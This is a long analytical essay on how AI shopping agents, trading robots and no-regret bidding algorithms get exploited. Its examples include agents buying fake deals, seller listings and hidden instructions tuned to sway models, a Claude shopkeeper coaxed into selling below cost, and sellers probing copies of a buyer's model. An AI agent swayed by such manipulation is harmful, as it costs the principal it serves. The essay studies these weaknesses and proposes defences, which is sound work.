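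Inventing an award is fraud, but it can also lead to adverse selection. A restaurant with real awards gains little from inventing another, while one with bad food may have no other way to attract an agent. Sellers could also work out which model an agent runs on and make false claims only to agents whose models act on them.

### Deals that are too good

Slobodan Manic, a columnist for the trade site Search Engine Journal, tested a cruder trap in November 2026. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic reports that nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If all nine models had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

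The result is good evidence that some agents don't treat a suspicious offer as a warning. It doesn't measure how often agents lose money in real shops, which also depends on how often they encounter such deals. The 37% figure would probably change with the size of the discount and the quality of the alternatives. It also weights every model equally, although some have far more users than others.

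The ACES estimates suggest one reason an agent might accept a fake deal. If the models responded to large price cuts as they did to those in the experiment, halving a product's price would raise its chance of being chosen from 10% to between 25% and 34%. An agent that always favors lower prices is most likely to choose a product whose price is impossibly low. It should instead consider why the seller would accept so little, just as a buyer in the "Acquiring a Company" problem must consider why the owner would accept an offer.

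Fake stores cause a similar problem. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real stores, and agents often can't tell the difference. In *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, F-Secure found that ChatGPT repeated a scam shop's sales story. F-Secure sells scam protection, so it has an interest in publicizing scams. In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, a writer describes losing $150 on a swimsuit from a fake store that an AI tool had recommended. The writer, not an agent, made the purchase, so the failure was in the AI's advice.

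### Agents that run a shop

An agent that buys stock for a business deals with suppliers repeatedly. Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, includes suppliers who overcharge or switch goods. Its score is the money the agent has at the end, which also depends on how well the agent sets prices and manages stock, so a high score doesn't prove that the agent can recognize a bad supplier.

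Agents in real trials have shown the opposite weakness, giving too much away to their customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded another AI shopkeeper to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

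The customers only needed to discover that the shopkeeper would give in, and didn't have to know more than it did about tungsten or fish. Employees and journalists testing an agent for fun are more persistent than ordinary customers, but a shop known for giving things away would soon attract persistent customers.

### How much agents really buy

Shopping agents were still a novelty during the 2025 holiday season. *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas* (Soper and Day, 2025) described a rush of new tools, including one from Google that could handle the checkout. By November 2026, CBS News was reporting that "millions of Americans" have agents shop online for them.

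Shopping agents are still a small part of the market. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reports that the cybersecurity company Cheq saw agent traffic grow a hundredfold in the 45 days after the release of consumer agents such as Instinct and Meta's Muse. Agents still made up a small fraction of total traffic. Adobe expected AI-assisted visits to American shopping sites to rise by 130% over the 2026 holiday season and total online spending to reach $275.1 billion, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). The 130% figure counts visits, not purchases, and probably includes many people who followed a chatbot's link and completed the purchase themselves.

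Many agents are also still poor shoppers. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test by Visa in which 22 agents each made 15 attempts to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Each simulated shopper had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window, but mentioned only some of them unless the agent asked. The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, from Google and Meta, reached 82%. The five most expensive agents averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%.

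These failures are not adverse selection, since an agent that forgets to ask about the return window would do badly even if every seller were honest. But they make adverse selection harder to detect, because a disappointed shopper can't easily tell whether the agent misunderstood the request or the seller took advantage of the agent.

No shop, payment company or regulator seems to have published field data on how much people lose when agents trade for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* comes closest to a field test, because its agents traded real goods. But the participants were colleagues, who had little reason to hide a fault from someone they would meet at work. Return rates would be a good first thing to measure. If agents attract bad products, shoppers should return more of what agents buy than of what people buy for themselves in the same category and at the same price.

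### Better data and better checks

Structured product data would give the agent separate fields for facts such as weight, material and guarantee length. Ordinary code could then compare unit prices without interpreting sales text. Structured data would also help with chatbots that make up a price when they can't find one, a problem The News International describes. But the seller usually fills in the fields, and a "material" field doesn't show whether the stitching will last. Besbes and colleagues' text lists were already structured, yet position and endorsements still influenced the models.

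Software around the model could counter some of these tendencies. It could shuffle the list several times and keep the product the model picks most often, or hold back every offer until at least three have arrived. Both would add a short delay, and neither would help against a product description that sways the model wherever it appears in the list.

The platform knows more than the agent because it sees returns and complaints from all buyers. Agents respond strongly to an "overall pick" tag, so the tag could be a powerful remedy if the platform gave it to products that few people return. It would make the problem worse if the platform sold the tag or gave it to its own products. F-Secure recommends that AI shopping tools check unfamiliar stores against scam databases, and it lists recently registered web addresses among the warning signs. Platforms can also use ratings and warranties, though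 these have the limits found in the simulated markets.

Some shops want to keep agents out. *Agents vs ecommerce* (Doctorow, 2026) argues that many online sellers profit from hidden fees and prices that are hard to compare, so they will always block tools that make comparison easy. Doctorow has long criticized these companies and gives little weight to their other reasons for blocking, although the essay concedes that some shoppers use agents to cheat, for example by holding a used item indefinitely. Blocking could make adverse selection worse, because fake stores have no reason to turn agents away and will make up a bigger share of what agents can reach if large shops block them.

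### Returns and spending limits

A right to return goods makes flimsy products less profitable. In the backpack example, suppose the seller has to refund the full $30 and can't resell a returned backpack. If buyers return a share r of the flimsy backpacks, the seller earns an average of 18 − 30r dollars per sale. Tuning the listing costs $8 per extra sale, so tuning loses money once buyers return more than a third of the flimsy backpacks.

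Many shoppers keep a disappointing product because returning it is a nuisance. An agent that fills in the forms and arranges the pickup could raise the return rate. But returns don't help when a product breaks after the return deadline, and a fake store won't honor them.

Payment companies are adding limits on what agents can spend. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal?* mentions wallets that let the user set a maximum amount and keep a person involved in purchases. A limit helps against fraud and gross errors, but it doesn't prevent adverse selection among products at normal prices. All the backpacks cost $30, so a $30 limit would let through the flimsy ones too. Asking the user to approve purchases from new sellers would help more, but it would be less convenient.

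### Does the law protect the principal?

The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, that consumer law assumes a person is doing the shopping. Disclosure rules, for example, are meant to show people a loan's interest rate or a food's ingredients, so they help less if no person reads the disclosures.

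Rules against false advertising should carry over more easily. If a seller describes a leaky tent as waterproof, the claim is false whether a person or a program reads it. The harder cases involve text that would mislead a program but not a person. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. A seller could argue that hidden instructions to an agent never misled a consumer, because no consumer saw them. The principal could reply that the agent was reading on the principal's behalf. A description tuned to a model's tendencies would be even harder to challenge if everything in it were true.

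When an agent buys the wrong thing, the seller, the company that made the agent and the principal could each be responsible for the loss. Roberts reports that the law is still unclear on rogue purchases and fraud by agents.

Bartholomew and Becher want every shopping agent to let users turn it off and take their preferences to a rival service. They also propose a standard label, checked by outside auditors, that would disclose which sources an agent consults, whether it favors affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. The label would help shoppers spot an agent that serves the seller's interests. Sellers could also use it to work out what to tune their listings for, although they can already learn much of that by running the model a few hundred times.

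## Traders who worked out a trading program's rule

Traders can also learn a program's rule by testing it. In 2007, two Norwegian day traders learned how a market-making robot set its prices by trading with it, and then made money by moving those prices. They needed no private information about the companies whose shares they traded. Norway's Supreme Court later cleared them by three votes to two.

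Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the traders as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The trading program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers.

### A large purchase and several small ones

The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes the robot as an ordinary market maker that usually quoted prices for certain shares on the Oslo stock exchange all day. Larsen and Veiby, who didn't know each other, both noticed that in some rarely traded shares the robot moved its buy and sell prices after every trade, however small. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper that this was "fairly obvious" after a few trades.

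They used the pattern in three phases:

1. The trader bought a fairly large number of shares at the robot's normal selling price. The robot then raised both of its prices.
2. The trader bought a few more shares at the new price, leaving most of the robot's offer unsold. The robot withdrew the rest and raised its prices again. The trader repeated this until the robot's buying price was high enough to make a profit.
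3. The trader sold all the shares back to the robot, which lowered its prices as it bought.

Suppose the robot buys at 99 and sells at 100, and moves both prices by 0.50 after each trade.

| Trade | Price | Robot's buying price afterwards | Robot's selling price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 1,000 | 100.00 | 99.50 | 100.50 |
| Trader buys 10 | 100.50 | 100.00 | 101.00 |
| Trader buys 10 | 101.00 | 100.50 | 101.50 |
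| Trader buys 10 | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |
| Trader buys 10 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Trader buys 10 | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| Trader sells 1,000 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Trader sells 50 | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |

The trader makes 2,000 on the 1,000 shares. The other 50 cost an average of 101.50, so they break even. Without the small purchases, the trader would have had to resell the 1,000 shares at 99.50, losing 500. Each purchase of 10 shares raises what the robot will pay for the 1,000 shares by 500.

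The method worked only in shares that few others were trading, and the traders usually had to finish within a few minutes. In the example, anyone else who owned the shares could have sold them to the robot at 102 first, and each sale would have cost the trader 500. Larsen and Veiby sometimes lost money. They also used the method in reverse, selling first to push the price down and then buying back.

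The charges covered 42 occasions for one trader and 30 for the other, between November 2007 and March 2008. One made about 243,000 kroner and the other about 156,000, before brokerage fees. Their combined profit was roughly $75,000 at the time, an average of about 5,500 kroner per occasion.

### What was wrong with the rule

Timber Hill had a good reason to raise its prices after a sale, because the buyer might have known something about the company. But someone who buys 10 shares has much less to gain from private information than someone who buys 1,000. The robot moved its prices by the same amount after either order, so the traders could change its prices with small orders and profit from a large one.

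The robot's program also ignored a clue in the second phase. The traders left shares unbought at one price and then paid a higher price for more. The expert witnesses said that a rational observer who saw this happen repeatedly would have realized that the buyer wanted something other than the shares.

### Why the Supreme Court acquitted

In October 2010, Oslo District Court convicted both traders of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The Supreme Court dismissed the prosecution's appeal on May 2, 2012.

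The Securities Trading Act prohibits trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secure an abnormal or artificial price. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, found that the traders had done both. In the second phase, they bought shares to create a price swing, whereas ordinary speculators buy shares to profit from one. The trades were still prohibited even though they were real and could lose money, and even though the prices lasted only minutes. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011 that an artificial price could break the same rule even if it lasted a single second.

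Webster still voted to acquit, because Norwegian courts can make an exception when the wording of a criminal law covers more than lawmakers meant to punish. For example, an investor who splits a large order into small ones to avoid driving up the price gives a misleading signal about demand, but lawmakers clearly didn't intend to make that a crime. Webster thought the main considerations were how the market regarded the conduct and whether it had harmed the market or could have.

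Some facts counted against the traders. They had deliberately manipulated the price without a worthy purpose, and had quickly reversed their trades, which the regulations list as a sign of manipulation. But the experts and many others in the market considered the method generally acceptable, and the traders had acted openly and given no false information. In its English summary, the Supreme Court of Norway (2012) says they "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market". The traders had helped to remove that inefficiency, since Timber Hill had stopped moving its prices after every trade.

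Webster also thought the risk to the market was small, because the traders mostly bought less than the robot offered and so gave other investors no reason to conclude that the price was too low. Webster admitted some doubt about this conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the trades gave misleading signals.

According to the judgment, a firm may sensibly choose an imperfect trading program and accept that people who understand it will sometimes profit, because a better program could cost more than it saves. Webster was reluctant to use criminal law to restrict how other investors adapt when a firm has made that choice.

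Judge Tønder dissented and didn't accept that exploiting a bad program is like exploiting a bad trader. A person who traded like the robot would soon notice the losses and stop, but the robot went on creating artificial prices for months because the people responsible for it hadn't noticed. Tønder thought the traders should have reported the flaw to the financial regulator. The dissent also gives some evidence that Timber Hill wasn't the only one affected. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

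### Trading bots on Ethereum

In a recent American case involving much more money, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in cryptocurrency in April 2023 from traders who used bots on the Ethereum blockchain. The bots had been exploiting ordinary users, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026). When a bot detected a user's incoming order, it bought first to push up the price, then sold after the user had bought at the higher price.

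Prosecutors said the brothers had lured the bots into a trap by exploiting a bug in MEV-Boost, a program used by most of the operators who validate Ethereum transactions. The charges were wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that this was the first federal prosecution of this type of scheme. The defense called the strategy legitimate and compared it to stealing a base in baseball (Unchained's *Mistrial declared after MEV brothers accused of 25 million exploit*).

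The jury couldn't agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* says the jurors had to decide who, if anyone, the brothers had defrauded, not what had happened. FindLaw says two of the three alleged victims never came forward.

On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers, which spares them a second trial. Wire fraud requires deception, and Clarke found no evidence that they had made a material misrepresentation. The trades also didn't take place on a regulated market whose rules prohibited such conduct. Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or broken some other law.

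This reasoning would not have cleared Larsen and Veiby. They traded on a regulated exchange, under a law that covers misleading trades even when nobody lies, so they needed Webster's exception. But they had only placed ordinary orders at prices the robot offered, while the brothers had exploited a bug in software that other people relied on.

American judges have been reluctant to punish cleverness in other markets too. In a manipulation case over swaps (contracts to exchange payments), Judge Richard Sullivan wrote that being smarter than one's counterparties is not illegal, as Nikolova reports in *NY Court dashes CFTC market manipulation claims against DRW Investments, Donald Wilson*. The owner of a trading program therefore can't count on criminal law to deter people who study its rule. Those people still risk conviction, since Larsen and Veiby would have lost if one more judge had sided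 with Tønder.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading program can also lose money without anyone working out its rule. On August 1, 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital received 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, traces the loss to a botched software update. A technician did not copy new code to one of eight servers, and that server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update accidentally reactivated the old code, which kept trading because in 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled when an order was complete. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way.

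Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the program from trading, and Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. The screen that staff used to monitor risk didn't show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

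Knight's orders gave some traders better prices than usual and others worse ones. The traders who benefited didn't have to understand the program. Knight would have lost money even if every counterparty had traded at random, because it had to close billions of dollars of positions it had never meant to take.

### Protecting a program with a known rule

Automatic loss limits would have helped Knight far more than Timber Hill. A limit for the whole firm must allow for normal bad days, so a loss of 5,500 kroner would not have triggered it. Timber Hill would have needed a separate, much lower limit for each share. Even that would have stopped the robot only after the traders had made some money, and anyone willing to trigger the limit could have shut the robot down.

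A better pricing rule would have removed the opportunity. If the robot in the example raised its prices by 0.50 for every 1,000 shares it sold, the five small purchases would add only 0.025 to its buying price, and the trader would lose 475 by reselling the 1,000 shares.

The robot also has to change its price during a large order, not just after it. Otherwise, a trader could buy 6,000 shares in small lots at an average of 101.50, which would push the robot's buying price up to 102, and then sell them all back at 102 for a profit of 3,000. If the robot's price fell steadily from 102 to 99 as it bought the shares back, the trader would receive an average of 100.50 and lose the spread of 1 per share. Constant-product pools on blockchains already adjust their prices this way.

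Simpler changes would help much less. Market makers usually defend themselves by widening the spread, but if the robot bought at 98 instead of 99, the trader would need only two more purchases of 10 shares to raise the robot's buying price to 102. If each trade were limited to 250 shares, the trader could buy the 1,000 shares in four lots, make the same five small purchases, sell in four lots, and still earn 1,925.

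Randomizing the robot's price steps wouldn't stop the scheme, because the trader can see the robot's buying price and wait until it is high enough. A random delay before the robot posts new prices would help more, since it would give other people time to sell to the robot first, but the robot would also lose some ordinary business. A program that learns from its losses might eventually change its rule, although a counterparty who knows how it learns can exploit that too.

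Monitoring could have ended the losses much sooner. The Oslo exchange's surveillance system raised alarms several times from December 2007, but the exchange didn't assign someone to the case until February, and it halted trading in one of the shares on March 14. Timber Hill's records would have shown the robot repeatedly selling shares and buying them back at a higher price minutes later, with the orders coming through the same broker. A program could check for this pattern and stop quoting when it appears, without waiting for someone to read an email.

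A firm can also look for such faults before it releases a program. It can simulate a market with no news and no other traders, and have a second program search for a series of trades that starts and ends with no shares but makes a profit. Any such profit can only come from a flaw in the pricing rule.

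## Buyers that learn by an algorithm the seller knows

Unlike Timber Hill's robot, some buying programs learn from their results, but this doesn't always protect them. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proved that a seller can take almost everything an item is worth to a buyer that uses one of several standard learning algorithms. In the paper's model, the buyer knows what each item is worth to it and the seller doesn't. The seller's only advantage is knowing how the buyer learns.

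### Regret and mean-based learning

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses among the same options, such as several possible bids. Its regret is what it lost by not sticking to the best single option:

regret = total from always choosing the best single option − the program's own total

A no-regret algorithm has an average regret per round that shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the payoffs are. Such algorithms suit bidding because they don't require a forecast of what rivals will do. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's search engine Bing which found that advertisers' bids were largely consistent with no-regret learning, although it didn't identify the algorithms behind them.

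One standard algorithm, exponential weights, keeps a running total of each option's payoffs and picks each option with probability proportional to (1 + ε)^total, where ε sets the speed of learning. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with k options, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, a suitable ε keeps the average regret below 2√(ln k / n). For two options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.017 per round.

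Exponential weights is also mean-based, meaning it nearly always picks the option with the best total so far. With two options and ε at 0.1, it has about a 99% chance of picking an option that is 50 ahead. Formally, an algorithm is mean-based if it picks an option with probability at most γ whenever that option's total is more than γT behind another's. Here T is the number of rounds, and γ shrinks toward zero as T grows.

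### Free items first, high prices later

Suppose a buyer values each item at $0.50 and chooses whether to buy in each of 1,200 rounds. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds, so the buyer's total gain from buying climbs to $300. The seller then charges $1. Each purchase now loses the buyer $0.50, but the total for buying stays above the total for not buying, which is zero, until the last round. A mean-based buyer therefore keeps buying and ends with a net gain of zero.

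The buyer earned zero, as it would have by always buying or never buying, so it has no regret in the technical sense. It could have kept $300 by leaving halfway through, but regret measures the buyer's earnings only against those of fixed choices.

The seller collects $600, which it could also have earned by charging $0.50 every time. The trick becomes useful when the seller doesn't know the buyer's value. In Braverman and colleagues' example, that value is $0.25 in half of the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. The buyer's algorithm keeps a separate total for each value. The best fixed prices, $0.25, $0.50 and $1, would each earn $300 over 1,200 rounds. Giving items away at first and then charging $1 earns $400.

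| Buyer's value | Rounds | Items received free | Items bought at $1 | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 600 | 300 | 100 | $0 |
| $0.50 | 300 | 150 | 150 | $0 |
| $1.00 | 300 | 150 | 150 | $150 |

When the buyer values an item at $0.25, it uses up its earlier gains by round 800 and stops buying, but when it values an item at $0.50, it keeps buying to the end. Counting the free items, it pays an average of $0.25 per item in the first case and $0.50 in the second, so the seller charges more for the items the buyer values more without learning the buyer's value.

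Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer can't know whether the high prices are permanent or a brief anomaly, so continuing to buy at a loss is less foolish than it looks.

### Taking almost all of the value

With more options, the seller can do better still. The main theorem states that for any fixed ε above zero, however small, the seller can earn at least

(1 − ε) × (buyer's average value) × T − o(T)

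where o(T) is an error that becomes negligible relative to T. In the example, this approaches $0.50 per round, or $600 over 1,200 rounds. No seller can take more than the full value from a no-regret buyer, because the buyer always has the option of paying nothing and getting nothing.

The theorem assumes a mean-based buyer that considers bids above its own value and doesn't reason about how its bids affect later prices. The buyer's value in each round must be an independent draw from the same distribution. The seller doesn't need to know that distribution or the buyer's exact algorithm, and can fix the whole price schedule in advance.

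The proof uses a series of options. Each option first gives the buyer nothing, then gives the item away, and finally charges $1. Each one starts giving the item away just as the previous one starts charging.

Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and each option is free for a tenth of the rounds that remain when its free stage begins. For a buyer with a value of $0.50:

1. The first option is free for 100 rounds and builds up a total of $50.
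2. It then charges $1, and its total falls by $0.50 per round while the second option's rises by $0.50. They meet after 50 rounds, so the buyer pays $1 about 50 times before it switches.
3. The second option remains free for another 40 rounds. When it starts charging, its total is $45, and the buyer pays $1 another 45 times before it switches to the third.

The payments, $50 + $45 + $40.50 + …, approach a total of $500, the full value of 1,000 items. If the buyer values each item at $0.25, the totals meet after 25 rounds instead of 50, and the payments approach $250. The same schedule therefore charges each buyer about what the items are worth to it. With 22 options, the seller gets about 90% of the value from any buyer that values the item at $0.90 or less.

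A rival seller would limit the damage. Suppose the buyer in the first example could always buy elsewhere for $0.30. The total for that option would grow by $0.20 a round and would pass the total for the luring seller after about 257 purchases at $1. By then, the buyer would have paid $257 for 857 items, or $0.30 each. The scheme suits advertising space better than physical goods because advertising space costs little to give away.

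### Several buyers

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. The seller can then earn almost all of the highest buyer's value in each round. To do so, it has to identify that buyer, so the auction must lead buyers to choose a different option for each value they might have.

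After some setup rounds, the auction runs in phases. The first half of each phase is an ordinary second-price auction, in which the option that matches the buyer's value builds up good total gains. In the second half, the winner also pays a large surcharge that uses up those gains. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues call their auction fairly impractical and don't intend it as a guide to practice.

### Buyers that never bid above value

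Both schemes work only if buyers bid more than an item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, a buyer can never gain by doing this, so a sensible program would rule it out. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can still profit from such a program by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it.

In the three-value example, the seller accepts only bids of $0.50 for the first 400 rounds and then accepts $0.25 as well. When the buyer's value is $1, bidding $0.50 gains it $0.50 a round from the start. Bidding $0.25 gains it $0.75 a round, but only from round 401, so the total from that bid doesn't catch up until the last round. The buyer therefore pays $0.50 throughout. The seller earns $350, compared with $300 from the best fixed price and $400 from the simple lure.

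A linear program gives the most that a seller can earn from such buyers. It chooses x and u to maximize the average revenue

Σ qᵢ(vᵢxᵢ − uᵢ), subject to uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ for every lower value vⱼ

where qᵢ is the probability of value vᵢ, xᵢ is the share of rounds in which a buyer with that value gets the item, and uᵢ is its average gain, which can't be negative. If the buyer could imitate its own behavior at a lower value, the right-hand side would also include uⱼ, the gain it makes at that value. The seller's extra profit comes from that missing term. In the example, the program's solution is exactly $350. For other distributions, the advantage over a fixed price can be arbitrarily large, but so can the gap between the seller's revenue and the buyer's full value.

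### Algorithms that resist

Braverman and colleagues also designed an algorithm that protects the buyer. It runs one learner for each value, and each learner can act as though the value were lower. In the example, the $0.50 learner would learn that imitating the $0.25 learner, which stops at round 800, earns it $50 instead of nothing. Against this algorithm, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

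However, this protection comes with higher regret. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, calculate that when values can be any number in a range, the algorithm's total regret over T auctions grows as T^(7/8), compared with √T for the best algorithms. Ignoring constants, that is about 178,000 over a million auctions, compared with 1,000.

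Kumar and colleagues proved that a simpler method, online gradient ascent, achieves √T regret and resists exploitation by the seller. After each auction, it shifts its bidding slightly in the direction that would have earned more. A closely related method is mean-based and exploitable, and differs only in how it handles limits. Suppose each method adjusts its probability of buying by 0.05 times the gain or loss from a purchase. The exploitable version keeps the full running sum, so 600 free items worth $0.50 each raise the sum to 15, although a probability can't exceed 1. When the price rises to $1, the sum stays above 1 for 560 rounds, and the buyer keeps buying. The resistant version caps the sum at 1 after every step, so it stops buying after 40 rounds at the higher price.

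In 2026, two papers showed independently that almost any no-regret algorithm can offer this protection if it receives the right feedback. They were Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, and Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*

In the simplest case, the program chooses a share p of rounds in which to buy and saves its purchases for the highest values. If m is the lowest value at which it buys, the program scores buying by m − price, the gain on its least valuable purchase. The proof then takes three steps:

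1. Never buying would score zero, so a low-regret algorithm's total of p × (m − price) can't be far below zero.
2. The seller earns p × price per round on average. Its total revenue is therefore at most the total of p × m, plus the regret.
3. A fixed price of m would earn p × m, which can't be more than the best fixed price earns.

In the three-value example, each free round now adds only $0.25 to the score for buying, and each expensive round subtracts $0.75. The score returns to zero after 200 expensive rounds, and from then on the program buys only when its value is $1. The seller earns $200 plus $100, the same $300 it would earn from a fixed price.

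Zhao's result holds with several bidders and when the auction format changes from round to round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bidder who bids zero pays nothing. Cai, Luo and colleagues extend their result to a buyer that doesn't know how its own values are distributed. They also construct a case in which a buyer does better than any fixed strategy but the seller still earns more than the best fixed price would bring in, so low ordinary regret isn't enough to hold the seller to that revenue.

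All these guarantees assume that the buyer knows what an item is worth before it bids. They would not have helped Zillow, which misjudged what the homes were worth. They also apply only to auctions. For strategic interactions in general, Hartline recommends algorithms with low swap regret, which means that they couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one option with another.

### Do language models learn this way?

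In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on repeated choices. The models had low regret in most tests, and their explanations often mentioned adding up or averaging past results and then choosing partly at random. Park and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the training data, a model trained to predict people's decisions would follow a standard mean-based algorithm.

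Other results suggest that GPT-4 doesn't simply follow totals. In one 500-round test, the better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 beat the standard algorithms when it saw the full history but did much worse than them when it saw only the running totals. A purchasing agent that remembers only how much it has gained from each supplier may therefore be easier to lure than one that records each price with its date.

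The test closest to the seller's trick is in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which tested Centaur, a language model built to imitate human choices. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped halfway through, after 50 trials. Some runs of Centaur never switched options. A mean-based algorithm would also have stayed with the first option for roughly another 50 trials, but so would a program that merely repeats its previous choice.

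Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found that GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek similarly tended to repeat their choices. When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models switched after only 1% to 10% of losses at the lowest randomness setting. But the odds never changed, so repeating a choice was usually right, and the models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning.

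The learning rule that Wang and colleagues fitted to these choices gives recent results more weight, so it isn't mean-based. With their estimated learning rates of 0.09 to 0.33, a buyer used to getting items worth $0.50 for free would start to prefer not buying after two to eight purchases at $1. A rule fitted to constant odds may not predict how the models react to a price rise. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 also stuck with its current goal for longer than people did. GPT-4o didn't improve with practice in Shah and colleagues' auctions. Ignoring past results would protect an agent from this lure but also prevent it from improving.

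None of these experiments included a seller that gave items away and then raised the price. Responses to such a seller probably vary, even between agents that use the same model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), a study of agents that set prices for sellers, concludes that the way a firm deploys a model determines how the model learns.

Extra training could make agents safer or more exploitable. Park and colleagues trained small models directly for low regret and proved that the simplest ones can end up following a standard algorithm. Kumar and colleagues class that algorithm's family as mean-based. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) trains for low swap regret instead, which should give better protection, but its proof covers only a very small model.

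### A seller with a copy of the buyer's model

A seller that can run a copy of the buyer's model can test thousands of price schedules on it and use the most profitable one on the real buyer, without working out how the buyer learns. It can also look for the highest price the copy accepts, instead of relying on the real buyer to reveal its limit in conversation.

The seller's copy of the agent is less useful if the seller doesn't know the agent's instructions. Many agents may run on the same public model, but each principal sets a different budget. Unpredictable answers also limit what the seller can earn. If the copy always accepts $70 but accepts $90 only half the time, and a refusal ends the sale, the seller earns more on average by quoting $70.

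Being predictable can also help the buyer. Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $100 to the principal. An agent that accepts any price up to $100 will get a quote close to $100. If the agent's code refuses anything above $45, a seller that tests a copy of the agent will find that $45 is the most it can get, and selling at that price still earns it $5. This works only if the real agent runs the same code as the copy, the seller has no better customer for the item, and the seller hasn't committed to a minimum price above $45.

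Keeping the algorithm secret offers some protection. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a player can't learn to steer every no-regret opponent to its own advantage without knowing more about the opponent's algorithm. But advertisers may not be able to keep their bidding algorithms secret. Kumar and colleagues note that advertising platforms often know these algorithms in detail and may even have designed them.

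### Different prices for identified buyers

A seller may also charge more to buyers it recognizes as willing to pay more. Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents*, show that this can leave the seller worse off once buyers start to disguise themselves. Their model applies to any buyer that can do so, though it isn't specifically about AI agents.

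Suppose half of the buyers value an item at $100 and half at $60, and a $100 buyer can pass for a $60 buyer at a cost of $10, perhaps by avoiding expensive products elsewhere on the site. If the seller always tracks buyers, every $100 buyer hides, and the seller has to charge everyone $60. If it tracks them only a quarter of the time, hiding saves a $100 buyer an average of $10, which is no more than it costs, so they have no reason to hide. The seller then earns an average of $80 per buyer when it tracks and $60 when it doesn't, or $65 overall.

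The seller therefore gains by limiting its own tracking, if buyers believe it will keep to the limit. An outside auditor could vouch for the limit, or buyers could judge the seller by its past prices. If an agent could hide for $2 by opening a new session, the seller's best tracking rate would fall from 25% to 5%.

Search engines may already adjust ad prices to individual bidders. Braverman and colleagues note that a company may be the only bidder for its own name and still face a minimum price that depends on its past bids. They mention anecdotal evidence that these minimum prices change over time, but search engines don't generally publish their formulas, and prices can change for reasons other than a bidder's history.

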